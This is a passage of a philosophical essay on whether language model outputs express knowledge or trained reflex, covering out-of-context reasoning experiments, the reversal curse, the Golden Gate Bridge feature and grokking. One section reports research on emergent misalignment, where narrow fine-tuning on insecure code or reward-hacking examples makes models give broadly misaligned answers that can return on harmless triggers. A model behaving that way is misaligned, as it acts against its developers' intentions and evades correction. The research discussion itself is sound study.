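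They classify fine-tuning with human feedback as counterconditioning. Suppose a model often calls users' questions stupid. Human raters give these answers low scores, and training makes such answers less likely. The low score serves as a negative value, like the electric shock from a collar used to stop a dog leaving the yard.

A user can also change the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. The network gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, and at temperature $T$ the probability of choosing it is

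$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the only candidates are "France", with a score of 2, and "Europe", with a score of 0. The probability of "France" is 0.88 at a temperature of 1, 0.73 at 2 and 0.98 at 0.5. Temperature never changes which token has the higher score, and it affects every choice of token in the same way. Gottlieb and colleagues are therefore right that it doesn't directly change any particular step. They compare it to electrodes that make someone think of food whenever they do maths, which would tell us nothing about how that person normally does maths.

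The remaining case is chatting, which Gottlieb and colleagues consider the hardest. A user can give a model examples in which 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and then ask what goes with 4. Models answer 9, as if they had worked out the rule $y = 2x + 1$. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that this in-context learning looks like real learning and not much like associative learning, but they deny that it is rational intervention.

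Their main argument concerns what it takes to act for a reason. Suppose a model gives Baltimore as the capital of Texas, and a user points out that Baltimore is not in Texas. This is a good reason to change the answer, but a good reason isn't always a *motivating* reason, the reason for which someone actually acts. Someone may eat vegetables only to please their parents, even though vegetables are also healthy. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a consideration can motivate you only if you believe it, and that any beliefs a language model has would be standing states stored in its weights. Chatting doesn't change the weights, so on their view the model can't acquire the belief that Baltimore is not in Texas, and this can't be its reason for changing the answer.

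### Whether a reason must change the weights

This argument has an implausible consequence for people. Imagine a woman whose amnesia makes her forget anything new after ten minutes. She is putting on her coat to go to the library when a friend reminds her that it is Sunday and the library closes on Sundays. She concludes that the library is closed and takes her coat off. Ten minutes later she has forgotten the conversation and reaches for her coat again. Her long-term memory has not changed, yet she clearly took her coat off for a reason. If reasons had to change long-term memory to count, we would have to deny this.

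Gottlieb and colleagues could say that she had a belief for ten minutes and acted on it. But a language model also has something that lasts as long as the conversation, because the text of the chat stays available and the network computes activations from it for each new token. Such a short-lived state might not count as a belief, but their definition of thoughts includes passing judgements as well as standing beliefs, and they don't explain why a passing judgement couldn't serve as a premise.

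The theories of inference they discuss don't require the weights to change either. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory, the rules of inference are a fixed part of the architecture, while the thoughts to which they apply come and go. In a language model, the fixed weights could implement the rules and the activations could carry the thoughts. Whether any model works like this is an open question, but fixed weights aren't evidence against it.

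A user's correction can change a model's response in the relevant sense even if the model names Baltimore again in the next conversation. The lutefisk example was convincing because the smell makes the diner feel sick even while they are thinking about the poison. The test is whether the response changes while the person has the reason in mind, which for a language model means during the conversation. If the model names Austin after the user's correction, its response has changed in a way the diner's does not.

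Gottlieb and colleagues consider another way in which chatting might count as rational. A message directs what engineers call the network's "attention", and people's attention can be rational or irrational. Following the philosopher Susanna Siegel, they hold that attention can be either only if the conclusion of an inference controls it. We would therefore have to know that a model makes inferences before we could call its attention rational. This may be true of attention, but we can't require the same of every response to a reason. The test was meant to detect inference from outside, and no language model could ever pass it if responses to evidence didn't count until we had established inference by other means.

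None of this shows that every change during a chat is a response to a reason. When Šekrst's small model reversed its answer about being conscious, the prompt had given it an instruction but no evidence. A fair test would compare the effects of a relevant reason and an irrelevant sentence that uses similar words. It would also check the consequences, since a model that has responded to the information about Baltimore should stop placing the city in Texas when it plans a road trip. Gottlieb and colleagues' remarks about chatting don't establish A2, but A2 may still be true of many particular outputs.

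### What models do with facts they read in training

Their account of training also depends on easy examples. In the "sleep furiously" case, the model learns to produce "peacefully" from text in which that word follows "sleep". It is less clear how the account applies when a model reads a statement in training and then changes its behaviour without having seen examples of the new behaviour. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning*, because the relevant fact comes from earlier training and not from the prompt.

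Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. The descriptions said, for example, that Pangolin answers in German and that Aardvark gives the international calling code of any country. The training text contained no examples of either chatbot doing this. The researchers then tested each chatbot with 100 prompts, each containing the chatbot's name and a question in English, such as "What's the weather like today?", and checked whether the model responded as the description said.

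Before this training, GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, gave the right kind of response 2 percent of the time. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, its accuracy was still at most 6 percent, which the researchers attributed to noise in their scoring. But when they replaced the copies with 300 different paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17 percent. Larger models were better at acting on the descriptions, though even the smallest could learn to recall them.

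The score of 17 percent is low, and association could explain it. Training may have linked "Pangolin" to the idea of German, and once that idea is active, German words may become more likely. The model then doesn't need to think that Pangolin *answers* in German. A harder version of the experiment left out the chatbot's name and asked how the assistant of a company called Latent would respond. The model had to combine the fact that Latent made Pangolin with the fact that Pangolin answers in German. The best model scored 9 percent, but two associations, one from Latent to Pangolin and one from Pangolin to German, could produce this result too. Berglund and colleagues use "reasoning" for any case where a training document influences an answer to which it has no obvious connection, so their use of the word doesn't settle whether the model made an inference.

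Another of their experiments is harder to explain by simple links. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training text also contained examples showing which source was right. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

| How often TechNews was right about the 40 chatbots | How often the model sided with TechNews about the other 20 |
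|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The training text gave both descriptions of these 20 chatbots but no examples, so nothing in it favoured TechNews's description of any one of them. The difference came from TechNews's record on the other 40. A more elaborate theory of conditioning might account for this, but the training did not simply present a stimulus without its usual consequence. However, the model only had to recall a description, and early attempts to make models act on the more reliable source were inconclusive.

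Berglund and colleagues also tested how stored facts affect learning from reward. They trained some copies of LLaMA-7B, a smaller model, on all the chatbot descriptions, and other copies on the same text without the descriptions of Pangolin. All the copies then had to write film reviews as Pangolin and received the reward

$$R = \text{sentiment} + 10 \times \text{German}$$

where "sentiment" runs from 0 to 1 according to how positive the review is, and "German" is 1 for a review in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. The copies that had never read about Pangolin learned to write more positive reviews and never discovered the much larger reward. After 500 training steps, the other copies answered in German 88 percent of the time and earned an average reward of 9.16, compared with 0.95.

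Both groups received rewards by the same formula, so the difference depended on the text they had been trained on before. The description of Pangolin made German answers likely enough for the reward to strengthen them. Afterwards, these copies tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. The stored description no longer determined when they used German, so a behaviour that began as a use of information had become more like a habit.

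*Connecting the Dots* (2024) later tested a more demanding form of out-of-context reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on pieces of information that together imply a fact none of them states. For example, an unnamed city's distance from Madrid fits many cities, but its distances from several cities may fit only one. Across five kinds of task, the models could state such facts and use them in new tasks without writing out any intermediate steps. They succeeded in some cases where models given the same kind of examples in the prompt failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

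In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o and another model on descriptions of invented chatbots, including one called Axolotl that replies with words beginning with vowels. They then trained the models step by step to reply like Axolotl and asked them their names. GPT-4o began to identify itself as Axolotl, but the effect was weaker in the other model. This resembles inferring the best explanation for a behaviour, although an association between "Axolotl" and vowels might produce the same answer.

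It also matters when an inference takes place. *Tell, don't show* (2023) points out that a model might combine stored facts while someone is using it, or it might already have derived the new fact during training and only have to retrieve it. The experiments with Pangolin don't distinguish between these possibilities.

According to A2, extinction and counterconditioning are the only ways to change a model's existing responses, but most of these experiments create new responses. A more direct test would start with a model that already answers as Pangolin in German. Researchers could train it on statements that Pangolin has switched to French, without any examples of French answers. If the model then answered in French, the change would be hard to describe as extinction, because "Pangolin" would never have appeared with an English or French answer. An associationist could still say that training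 had built a stronger link between "Pangolin" and French. To rule that out, the statements would have to imply the switch without mentioning French, as in "Pangolin now uses the official language of Monaco."

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund and colleagues also trained a model on the sentence "Johann Xavier Smith was the mayor of Icardsville in 2014". When they prompted it with "The mayor of Icardsville in 2014 was called", it didn't produce his name. Training on "A is B" had not made "B is A" any more likely. Researchers call this failure the *reversal curse*.

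The slogan needs care, because swapping the parts of a true sentence often makes it false. For example, all dogs are mammals, but not all mammals are dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the failure in terms of a relation $R$ and its inverse $R^{-1}$. The model learns that $A\,R\,B$, such as that Anna is Ben's mother, but can't complete the inverse statement $B\,R^{-1}A$, that Ben's mother is Anna.

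This is good evidence that training often stores less than the fact itself. A person who knows that Smith was the mayor can normally use this knowledge whether the question starts with Smith or with the town, but a link formed in one direction can't be used both ways. Associationists have long known that the order of learning matters. Someone who always hears "salt and pepper" will go from "salt" to "pepper" more easily than the reverse.

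The failure plausibly comes from how models learn. A model trained on the sentence about Smith has to predict "Icardsville" from the words before it, but never has to predict "Smith" from "Icardsville". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments that support this explanation. When the training data contained facts in both orders, models became almost equally accurate in both directions. The study concludes that the failure comes from a bias towards the order of the training text rather than an inability to understand inverse relations. It adds that language models that don't generate text strictly from left to right show the problem less.

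So the reversal curse counts against saying that a single training sentence gives a model flexible knowledge, but not against all represented knowledge in networks. A fact that appears on the web in many forms, such as the capital of France, is likely to occur in both orders. The curse also concerns facts that a model must retrieve from its weights. If a user includes the sentence about Smith in the prompt and asks who was mayor of Icardsville, a present-day chatbot will answer easily. In this respect, a fact in the prompt can be more flexible than one in the weights, which is awkward for the view that only the weights can hold a model's reasons.

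### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on many others. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure computer code. The models became misaligned in many other areas too, giving answers that went against their developers' intentions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. They have found similar effects after training on risky financial advice and on examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it began to act in general as if it were living in that century.

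Studies disagree about how reliably narrow training causes emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 models with published weights and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models (correlation 0.67). Models usually mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned, and in most cases stopping training early prevented the misalignment while keeping more than 90 percent of task performance. By contrast, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found emergent misalignment in all four of its models after each of three kinds of narrow training. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the measured rate changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and the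 usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also describes three competing explanations. The first is that the earlier training left the model with something like a villainous character, or *persona*, which the narrow training strengthens. Researchers have found directions in the activations that seem to correspond to this persona and can use them to steer the model's behaviour. The second is that the model might generalise from what the examples imply, since a programmer who hands over insecure code without a warning may well be malicious. The third is that the effect comes from properties of the training process itself.

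There is some evidence that the narrow training builds partly on what a model learned earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before the narrow training. From these they could predict how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards.

If the persona explanation is correct, a single internal feature affects answers on many subjects, which is more than a link between one stimulus and one response. But the feature needn't be represented knowledge, because it may not stand for anything that it could be right or wrong about. The bird-name result fits either reading. The model might represent the date as nineteenth-century, which would be false and would explain a wide range of its answers. Or the old bird names might just activate other words that appear in old books. We could tell these readings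 apart by asking questions that require the model to calculate with the date, such as how long ago the Battle of Waterloo took place.

Emergent misalignment fits Gottlieb and colleagues' account better when researchers try to remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews such attempts. Three common methods made misaligned answers rarer, but certain triggers, including some entirely harmless prompts, still produced them. Extinction in animals and people has a similar weakness, since a response that seems to have disappeared can return. Psychologists disagree about whether extinction breaks the old link or only adds a new one that depends on the context.

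This similarity supports A2 for misaligned answers of this kind, but A2 is about every step a language model takes. A2 gets much less support from the experiment with the two news sources, or from a model that corrects its answer when a user gives it a relevant fact. The same model may respond to reasons on some subjects and only to further conditioning on others.

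## What in a system's organisation would separate knowledge from reflex

One reply to the uniform-training argument is that the difference between reflex and knowledge lies in how a state works now, whatever process produced it. This reply comes from functionalism, which defines a mental state by its causal role, that is, by what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to. On this view, the answer "Paris" expresses knowledge if the state behind it has the right role in the network. People can accept functionalism about knowledge even if they doubt it about pain.

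If the reply is right, the distinction between reflex and knowledge applies to any system that could be organised in either way. To decide whether "Paris" is knowledge or reflex, we also need to know what role a state must play in a system to count as knowledge. Philosophers have proposed several marks of that role.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. A large team of programmers first lists every possible conversation of that length in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by working out how Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with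 those three sentences, and so on.

Nobody could build this machine, which philosophers now call Blockhead. If there are $10^{15}$ meaningful twenty-word sentences, as Block supposes for the sake of argument, then an hour's exchange of 100 sentences could go in $(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. But the machine only has to be conceivable for the argument to work. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

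Block gives two reasons for this verdict, and one can hold without the other. The first is that the machine only repeats what its programmers thought of, so if it makes a clever pun, one of them came up with it. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The second is that the machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, though Block admits that he can't say exactly what this richness is. If the same list had come about by pure chance, nobody would have thought of the pun, so the first reason would not apply. The second still would, because the machine would still only match strings of text. The functionalist reply depends on this second reason, which concerns how the machine is organised rather than where its responses came from.

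Block is not a functionalist, and he says his result helps those who doubt functionalism. The machine shows that organisation matters but leaves open whether anything else does. He also stresses that intelligent systems might be organised in more than one way. If Martians talked and traded with us but turned out to process information very differently, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they weren't intelligent. So the marks of knowledge shouldn't simply describe how human brains work.

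*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's diagnosis, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes, accounts for its lack of intelligence. Even if that is correct, the example shows that two systems can give the same answers for an hour while working in completely different ways, and the functionalist reply depends only on that point.

Language models aren't literally Blockheads. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) point out that models memorise some training text word for word but also produce text that appears nowhere in it, and that their capacity for memorising is limited. Individual answers could still work like entries in a table. In their earlier survey, Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which deep networks learned randomly assigned labels for millions of items. No principle connected the items to their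 labels, so the networks must have memorised them.

### Availability to many inferences

One proposed mark of knowledge is that it can serve as a premise in reasoning about almost anything. Stich (1978) introduced this mark in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* to separate beliefs from other states that help produce them.

English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, usually without being able to say why. Suppose that they do this by means of stored grammatical rules, and that one of these is rule $r$. A linguist may also believe, as a piece of theory, that $r$ is a rule of English. Now suppose both of them come to believe that if $r$ is a rule of English, then Noam Chomsky is badly mistaken. The linguist will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. The ordinary speaker won't, although $r$ is stored in the speaker's head too, because the stored rule only affects speaking,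 understanding and judging sentences. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" and states like the stored rule inferentially isolated. (He adds a second difference, that people are normally able to become conscious of their beliefs, but represented knowledge doesn't require consciousness.)

An isolated state can still represent something. In experiments by Béla Julesz, people looked at two patterns of random dots, one with each eye. When Julesz shifted part of one pattern sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of or behind the rest. Some state in the visual system must register how far the dots have shifted, and it can presumably be inaccurate, but the viewer can't use it to reason about anything except apparent depth. Stich's test therefore separates beliefs from more specialised representations, and an output that fails it need not be a reflex.

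It seems possible to know something without using it in every inference where it is relevant. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes Ben, a forgetful driver who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. The next morning he drives towards it anyway. He also forgets to allow extra time, and he asks his spouse to collect the dry cleaning although his new route passes the shop. But he remembers the email as soon as he sees the bridge, so it seems more natural to say that he failed to use his knowledge than that he didn't know the bridge was closed.

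*Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* considers cases where what people say conflicts with what they do, and argues more generally that the states behind both meet such standards imperfectly. So we can't require knowledge to be fully available, in people or in networks. Full availability would certainly be enough for a state to count as knowledge, since a state has to stand for something to serve as a premise on any subject.

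### Recombination and independence from the stimulus

The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a test based on whether the parts of a thought can be recombined. According to his *generality constraint*, someone who can think that $a$ is $F$ and that $b$ is $G$ must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$ and that $b$ is $F$. If you can think that Paris is rainy and that Lyon is hilly, you can also think that Paris is hilly. A bare link between the words "Paris" and "rainy" fails this test because it has no parts that can be used in other thoughts.

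Recombining words is much easier than recombining thoughts. Block describes a two-hundred-line program, written by Joseph Weizenbaum in the 1960s, that imitates a psychiatrist. If a user types "My boyfriend made me come here", the program can later ask whether something has to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". It can do the same with a sentence about a landlord or a giraffe, because it only swaps pronouns and puts the result into a template. So flexible recombination in the output is not enough for knowledge.

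Knowledge doesn't require full generality. A rat may know where the food is in a maze and use this knowledge from several starting points without being able to combine *food* with every other idea it has. But a state that couldn't combine with any others could hardly guide many behaviours, so we should expect knowledge to allow some recombination.

Researchers have studied recombination in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, by leaving certain combinations out of the training data and then testing the network on them. For example, a word might appear in training only as the subject of a sentence. Millière and Buckner report near-perfect results when the network has to put a known word into a familiar structure, but almost complete failure when it has to build new structures, such as longer chains of phrases like "the cup on the table in the kitchen". Researchers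 later traced part of this failure to accidental features of how the test answers were written, and performance improved significantly once they removed these features. A network's knowledge of sentence structure may therefore be narrower than its fluency suggests, but these results don't settle whether any particular answer is a reflex.

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp adds that a thinker should be able to use a concept when nothing in the surroundings calls for it. Shea (2022) likewise considers using concepts to work out what to do, without a current stimulus, just as important as using them to sort what one sees. Shea's concept of Paris gives him the belief that Paris is the capital of France, but it can also help him simulate situations, such as a trip he hasn't taken.

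A quiz contestant who speaks only when asked may still know the answers, so we shouldn't take this mark literally and rule out every language model because it produces nothing without an input. The better question is how closely the form of the stimulus controls which information the system uses. Suppose a user wants to watch a debate in the French parliament and then visit a museum within walking distance. The user doesn't mention Paris or ask for a capital, but a good reply depends on the fact that Paris is France's capital. A model's own earlier words also become part of its input as it writes, so it may bring in information that the user's message didn't directly prompt.

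Independence from the stimulus is useful evidence of knowledge, but it isn't sufficient. A tune can come into someone's head for no apparent reason without showing that the person knows anything about it. The French parliament example is also weaker than it looks, since training may have linked "French parliament" directly to "Paris".

### A common cause behind a family of answers

The marks so far describe what a system can do with a state. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed one that concerns the mechanism, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models.

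Budding imagines a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have a separate process for every sentence it has learned, or it might have one process that takes part in all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, however the question is worded, and another for all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate. Davies calls the second kind of network *causally systematic*, meaning that where a group of inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common cause inside the network is responsible for all of them.

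A network like this has what Davies calls *tacit knowledge*. Its behaviour doesn't just happen to fit the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, even though the network stores no readable statement of that fact. Budding illustrates mere fit with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers might fit both the rule that cats have pointy ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils, and we couldn't tell from the answers alone which rule, if either, describes what happens inside the network.

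A causal intervention can separate the two kinds of network. If a network's answers about the Eiffel Tower's location have a common cause, altering that cause should change them all. If the network has memorised each sentence separately, altering one process will change only one answer. Blockhead clearly belongs with the second kind. Block also describes a version that stores its conversations as a branching tree, so that conversations with the same opening share a branch. Cutting that branch would change many answers at once, but those answers share a cause because their conversations begin with the same words, not because they are about the same thing.

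Davies himself thought that neural networks with distributed representations, in which many units together represent each thing, could not be causally systematic. He argued that a causally systematic network needs a feature that all inputs with a similar meaning share and that sends them into the same process. The pattern of activity for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so he concluded that these networks have no such feature. Budding replies that the feature needn't be identical in every case. Language models turn words into vectors (lists of numbers), and words with similar meanings get similar vectors, which she thinks is enough to send them through similar processing.

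Her reply makes common causes plausible but doesn't guarantee them, because a small difference in the input can sometimes send a network down a different path. Testing for them therefore requires interventions, and Budding relies on one by Meng and colleagues from 2022. They first disrupted a model's activations until it no longer answered a factual question correctly, then restored the original values bit by bit to find which ones brought the answer back. Next they edited the model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change carried over to differently worded prompts, and the edited model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on a walk to the tower. Budding calls this evidence compelling but preliminary, and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in any stronger sense.

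The human blink is a hard case for Davies's mark. A bright flash, a loud bang and a puff of air all make the eyes close, through the same nerve. These stimuli even have something like a shared meaning, since each may signal danger to the eye. Yet blinking is a standard example of a reflex. The common cause leads to only one kind of behaviour, whereas represented knowledge must be able to guide many, so a common cause is not sufficient for knowledge. It does seem necessary, because if a system had an entirely separate process for every response, no single state could guide more than one.

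### A role that explains success

Other proposals concern what a state contributes when the system gets things right. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation generally require that a state carry information about some feature of the world and that the system use it. For representations that work like maps, Nicholas Shea adds that the system's success must depend on the match between the map and its subject.

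Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report similar requirements from Yetman and Williams. Under these requirements, a state represents $X$ only if it is part of the mechanism behind the system's reliable behaviour towards $X$ and if how the system uses it explains why the system succeeds.

The state must explain success because of what it stands for. A chess player's blood sugar helps to explain why she won, but it doesn't stand for anything on the board. Her memory that her opponent's bishop is pinned explains her winning move through what it stands for, since the same memory would have led her to lose if the bishop had been free.

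Information and use together don't settle what a state represents, as Millière and Buckner illustrate with a frog. Suppose a state in the frog's brain makes it snap at flies, and bees sometimes cause the same state. We could say that the state represents flies and is wrong about the bees, or that it represents flies-or-bees and is always right. Since a representation must be able to be wrong, we need a way to decide between these descriptions. Most theories appeal to the state's *function*, what it is supposed to respond to and do.

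### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A result from 2024 lets us apply these marks to a real case. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic studied the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that breaks a model's activations down into many components, called features, of which only a few are active at once. One of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

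Beckmann and Queloz describe three tests of a model's Golden Gate Bridge feature, two of which were for *sensitivity* and *specificity*. In the sensitivity test, the feature became active when a text named or described the bridge ("the colored bridge in SF"), in different languages, and when the model received a picture of it. In the specificity test, other bridges and San Francisco landmarks might activate the feature weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its strongest activations, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or famous sights.

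In the third test, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum while the model answered questions. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally replies that it has none. With the feature fixed, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour, towers and cables. It also kept bringing other conversations back to the bridge.

The first two tests are good evidence of a common cause with a shared meaning. The descriptions, languages and pictures have little in common except the bridge, so a link from one particular phrase couldn't explain the results.

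The intervention shows that the feature affects what the model does, but it is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem. Making a leg jerk by stimulating a nerve with an electrode doesn't show that the nerve represents anything. The intervention also set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside its normal range, and a mere association with the bridge would be enough to bring up the orange, the towers and the cables. A more informative test would be to turn the feature off and ask the model how to drive from San Francisco to Marin County, which is across the bridge. If the model then gave worse answers about the bridge but not about other crossings, the feature would help to explain why it normally answers questions about the bridge correctly.

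Another feature in Claude 3 Sonnet raises the frog problem. It responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges, and also to wormholes, the hypothetical shortcuts through space. We can't tell from its activations alone whether it is a feature for transport infrastructure that responds to wormholes by mistake, or a feature for ways of getting from one place to another that responds to them correctly.

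### How training might give a state its function

Mollo and Millière propose that training gives a state its function, much as reward does in Dretske's account of the rat and the lever. If training kept and strengthened a state because it tracked some fact, then tracking that fact is its function.

As Millière and Buckner explain, next-token prediction clearly selects for states that track features of language, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. It is less obvious that it gives any state the function of tracking the world outside the text. Mollo and Millière therefore rely mostly on later training with human preferences, because people prefer factually accurate answers. On their account, a language model doesn't need a camera or a robot body to represent the world, and having one wouldn't be enough, because representation depends on the kind of selection the model's states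 have gone through.

This turns the uniform-training argument around, because the training history becomes the very thing that allows internal states to be right or wrong.

Human raters may prefer an answer because it *seems* accurate. If most of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, preference training might select a state because it matched their belief rather than the fact. Raters' belief about the capital of France matches the fact, so we can't tell from the history of selection whether the state has the function of tracking the fact or the belief.

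The view that only present organisation matters faces a more basic problem. A computer could generate random weights that happen to be identical to those of a trained model. The two models would give the same answers and respond identically to every intervention. But if function requires a history of selection, the accidental model's states have no functions and can't misrepresent anything. One solution is to say that history determines what a state is about and present organisation determines whether it works as knowledge or as a reflex. Functionalists can accept this if they give up the claim that history makes no difference at all.

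### Whether the problem returns one level down

Suppose researchers find a state in a network that becomes active at every mention of France and helps to produce "Paris". A defender of the uniform-training argument can say that training strengthened a link from "France" to this state and another from the state to "Paris", so the researchers have found two reflexes in a row rather than knowledge. The defender can say the same about any further states that interact with this one, because training formed those links too.

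Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related doubt. Any model that learns to predict complicated data has to compress it, and efficient compression requires internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. We should therefore expect to find a feature that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge, and the correlation alone doesn't show that the feature is *about* the bridge.

The objection is right that every part of the network is a trained link, but the whole need not work like one. The network with a hidden layer responds to either of two stimuli alone but not to both together. It consists entirely of simple connections, none of which does this by itself.

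The arrangement of the links also makes a measurable difference, even if the links are all of exactly the same kind. Suppose there are 20 ways of referring to France and 30 tasks for which its capital matters. A system that linked each phrase separately to each task would need 20 × 30 = 600 links, and changing one link would change one response. If all the phrases lead to one central state that feeds all the tasks, the system needs only 20 + 30 = 50 links, and changing the central state can affect all 600 combinations.

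But a central state could still be a mere relay, and here the objection connects with an argument by the American philosopher William Ramsey. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), he argues that an internal state doesn't count as a representation just because it responds reliably to something and passes the effect on. Anyone who calls it a representation must show that its standing for something helps explain what a description of it as a relay would not. When a visitor presses a doorbell, current flows through a wire and the bell rings. We could say that the current represents a visitor, but this wouldn't help us understand the bell any better.

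Millière and Buckner describe a test that partly meets this demand. Suppose a model uses a plural verb with a singular subject. Researchers can use a probe to check whether the model's activations wrongly mark the subject as plural. If they do, researchers can change the activations to mark it as singular and see whether the verb becomes correct. If it does, that would suggest that the model made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner note that the test presupposes a theory of what the state is supposed to track. Without one, the doorbell would pass too, because when a short circuit rings the bell, there is current in the wire although nobody is at the door, and cutting the current stops the ringing.

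A wider range of effects would do more to meet Ramsey's demand. Suppose we edit a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. If the edited state represents the tower's location, we can predict the model's answers to questions nobody has asked it yet. Its answer about which language a visitor needs to chat with the locals should change to German, and its estimate of the train time from Warsaw should fall. Its answers about the tower's height and opening year should stay the same. The answers that change all depend on where the tower is. Someone who described the state only as a relay would have to list its effects one at a time and would have no reason to expect the next one.

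The visit to the Brandenburg Gate is some evidence of knowledge, but a chain of associations from the tower to Berlin and from Berlin to its best-known monument would also produce it. The journey from Warsaw is a better test because the model has to combine the new location with other information. If the edit also changed the tower's height, or left the journey unchanged, the relay description would fit better.

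To count as represented knowledge, a state must therefore be the common cause of effects that depend on the subject rather than the wording, it must help explain success at varied tasks, and there must be some standard by which it can be wrong. I don't expect any one of these conditions to be enough alone, as the blink and the doorbell show, but a state that met all three would qualify even if it was not a belief in Stich's sense. Recombination and independence from the stimulus are evidence that a state meets them.

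## Evidence on whether one training method produces different mechanisms

The uniform-training argument assumes that gradient descent produces the same kind of mechanism for every output. Researchers can test this by examining the internals of trained networks to see whether one training method produces both links to particular inputs and procedures that work on inputs that were not in the training data.

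### From memorised sums to calculation

The best-understood case is a very small network that does one kind of sum. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of such problems and found that a network could go from chance to perfect accuracy on new problems long after it had learned its training examples. They called this late improvement grokking.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside a network when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which you add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. They used 30 percent of the 12,769 possible problems for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training problems right but did badly on the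 others. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 percent.

The finished network treats numbers as angles. It turns a number $a$ into the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and stores the sine and cosine of that angle. It does the same for $b$, and then combines the two using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

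$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output layer then gives each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The right answer gets the highest score because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of full turns. Here the angle is $k(a+b-c)/113$ turns, which is a whole number only if 113 divides $k(a+b-c)$. Since 113 is prime and $k$ lies between 1 and 112, 113 must divide $a+b-c$, so $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113. For 100 + 20 and the answer 7, $a+b-c$ is 113, so the angle is $k$ full turns.

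A single value of $k$ would leave a very small margin between the right answer and some wrong ones. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network therefore uses five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. With equal weights, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 would score only 1.4, because most of the other waves are lower at that answer.

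Patterns are easy to find in a large set of numbers, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account with *ablations*, which remove or replace part of a network to see how its performance changes. Each of the five waves corresponds to two directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine, making ten directions in total.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines | $2.48 \times 10^{-7}$ |
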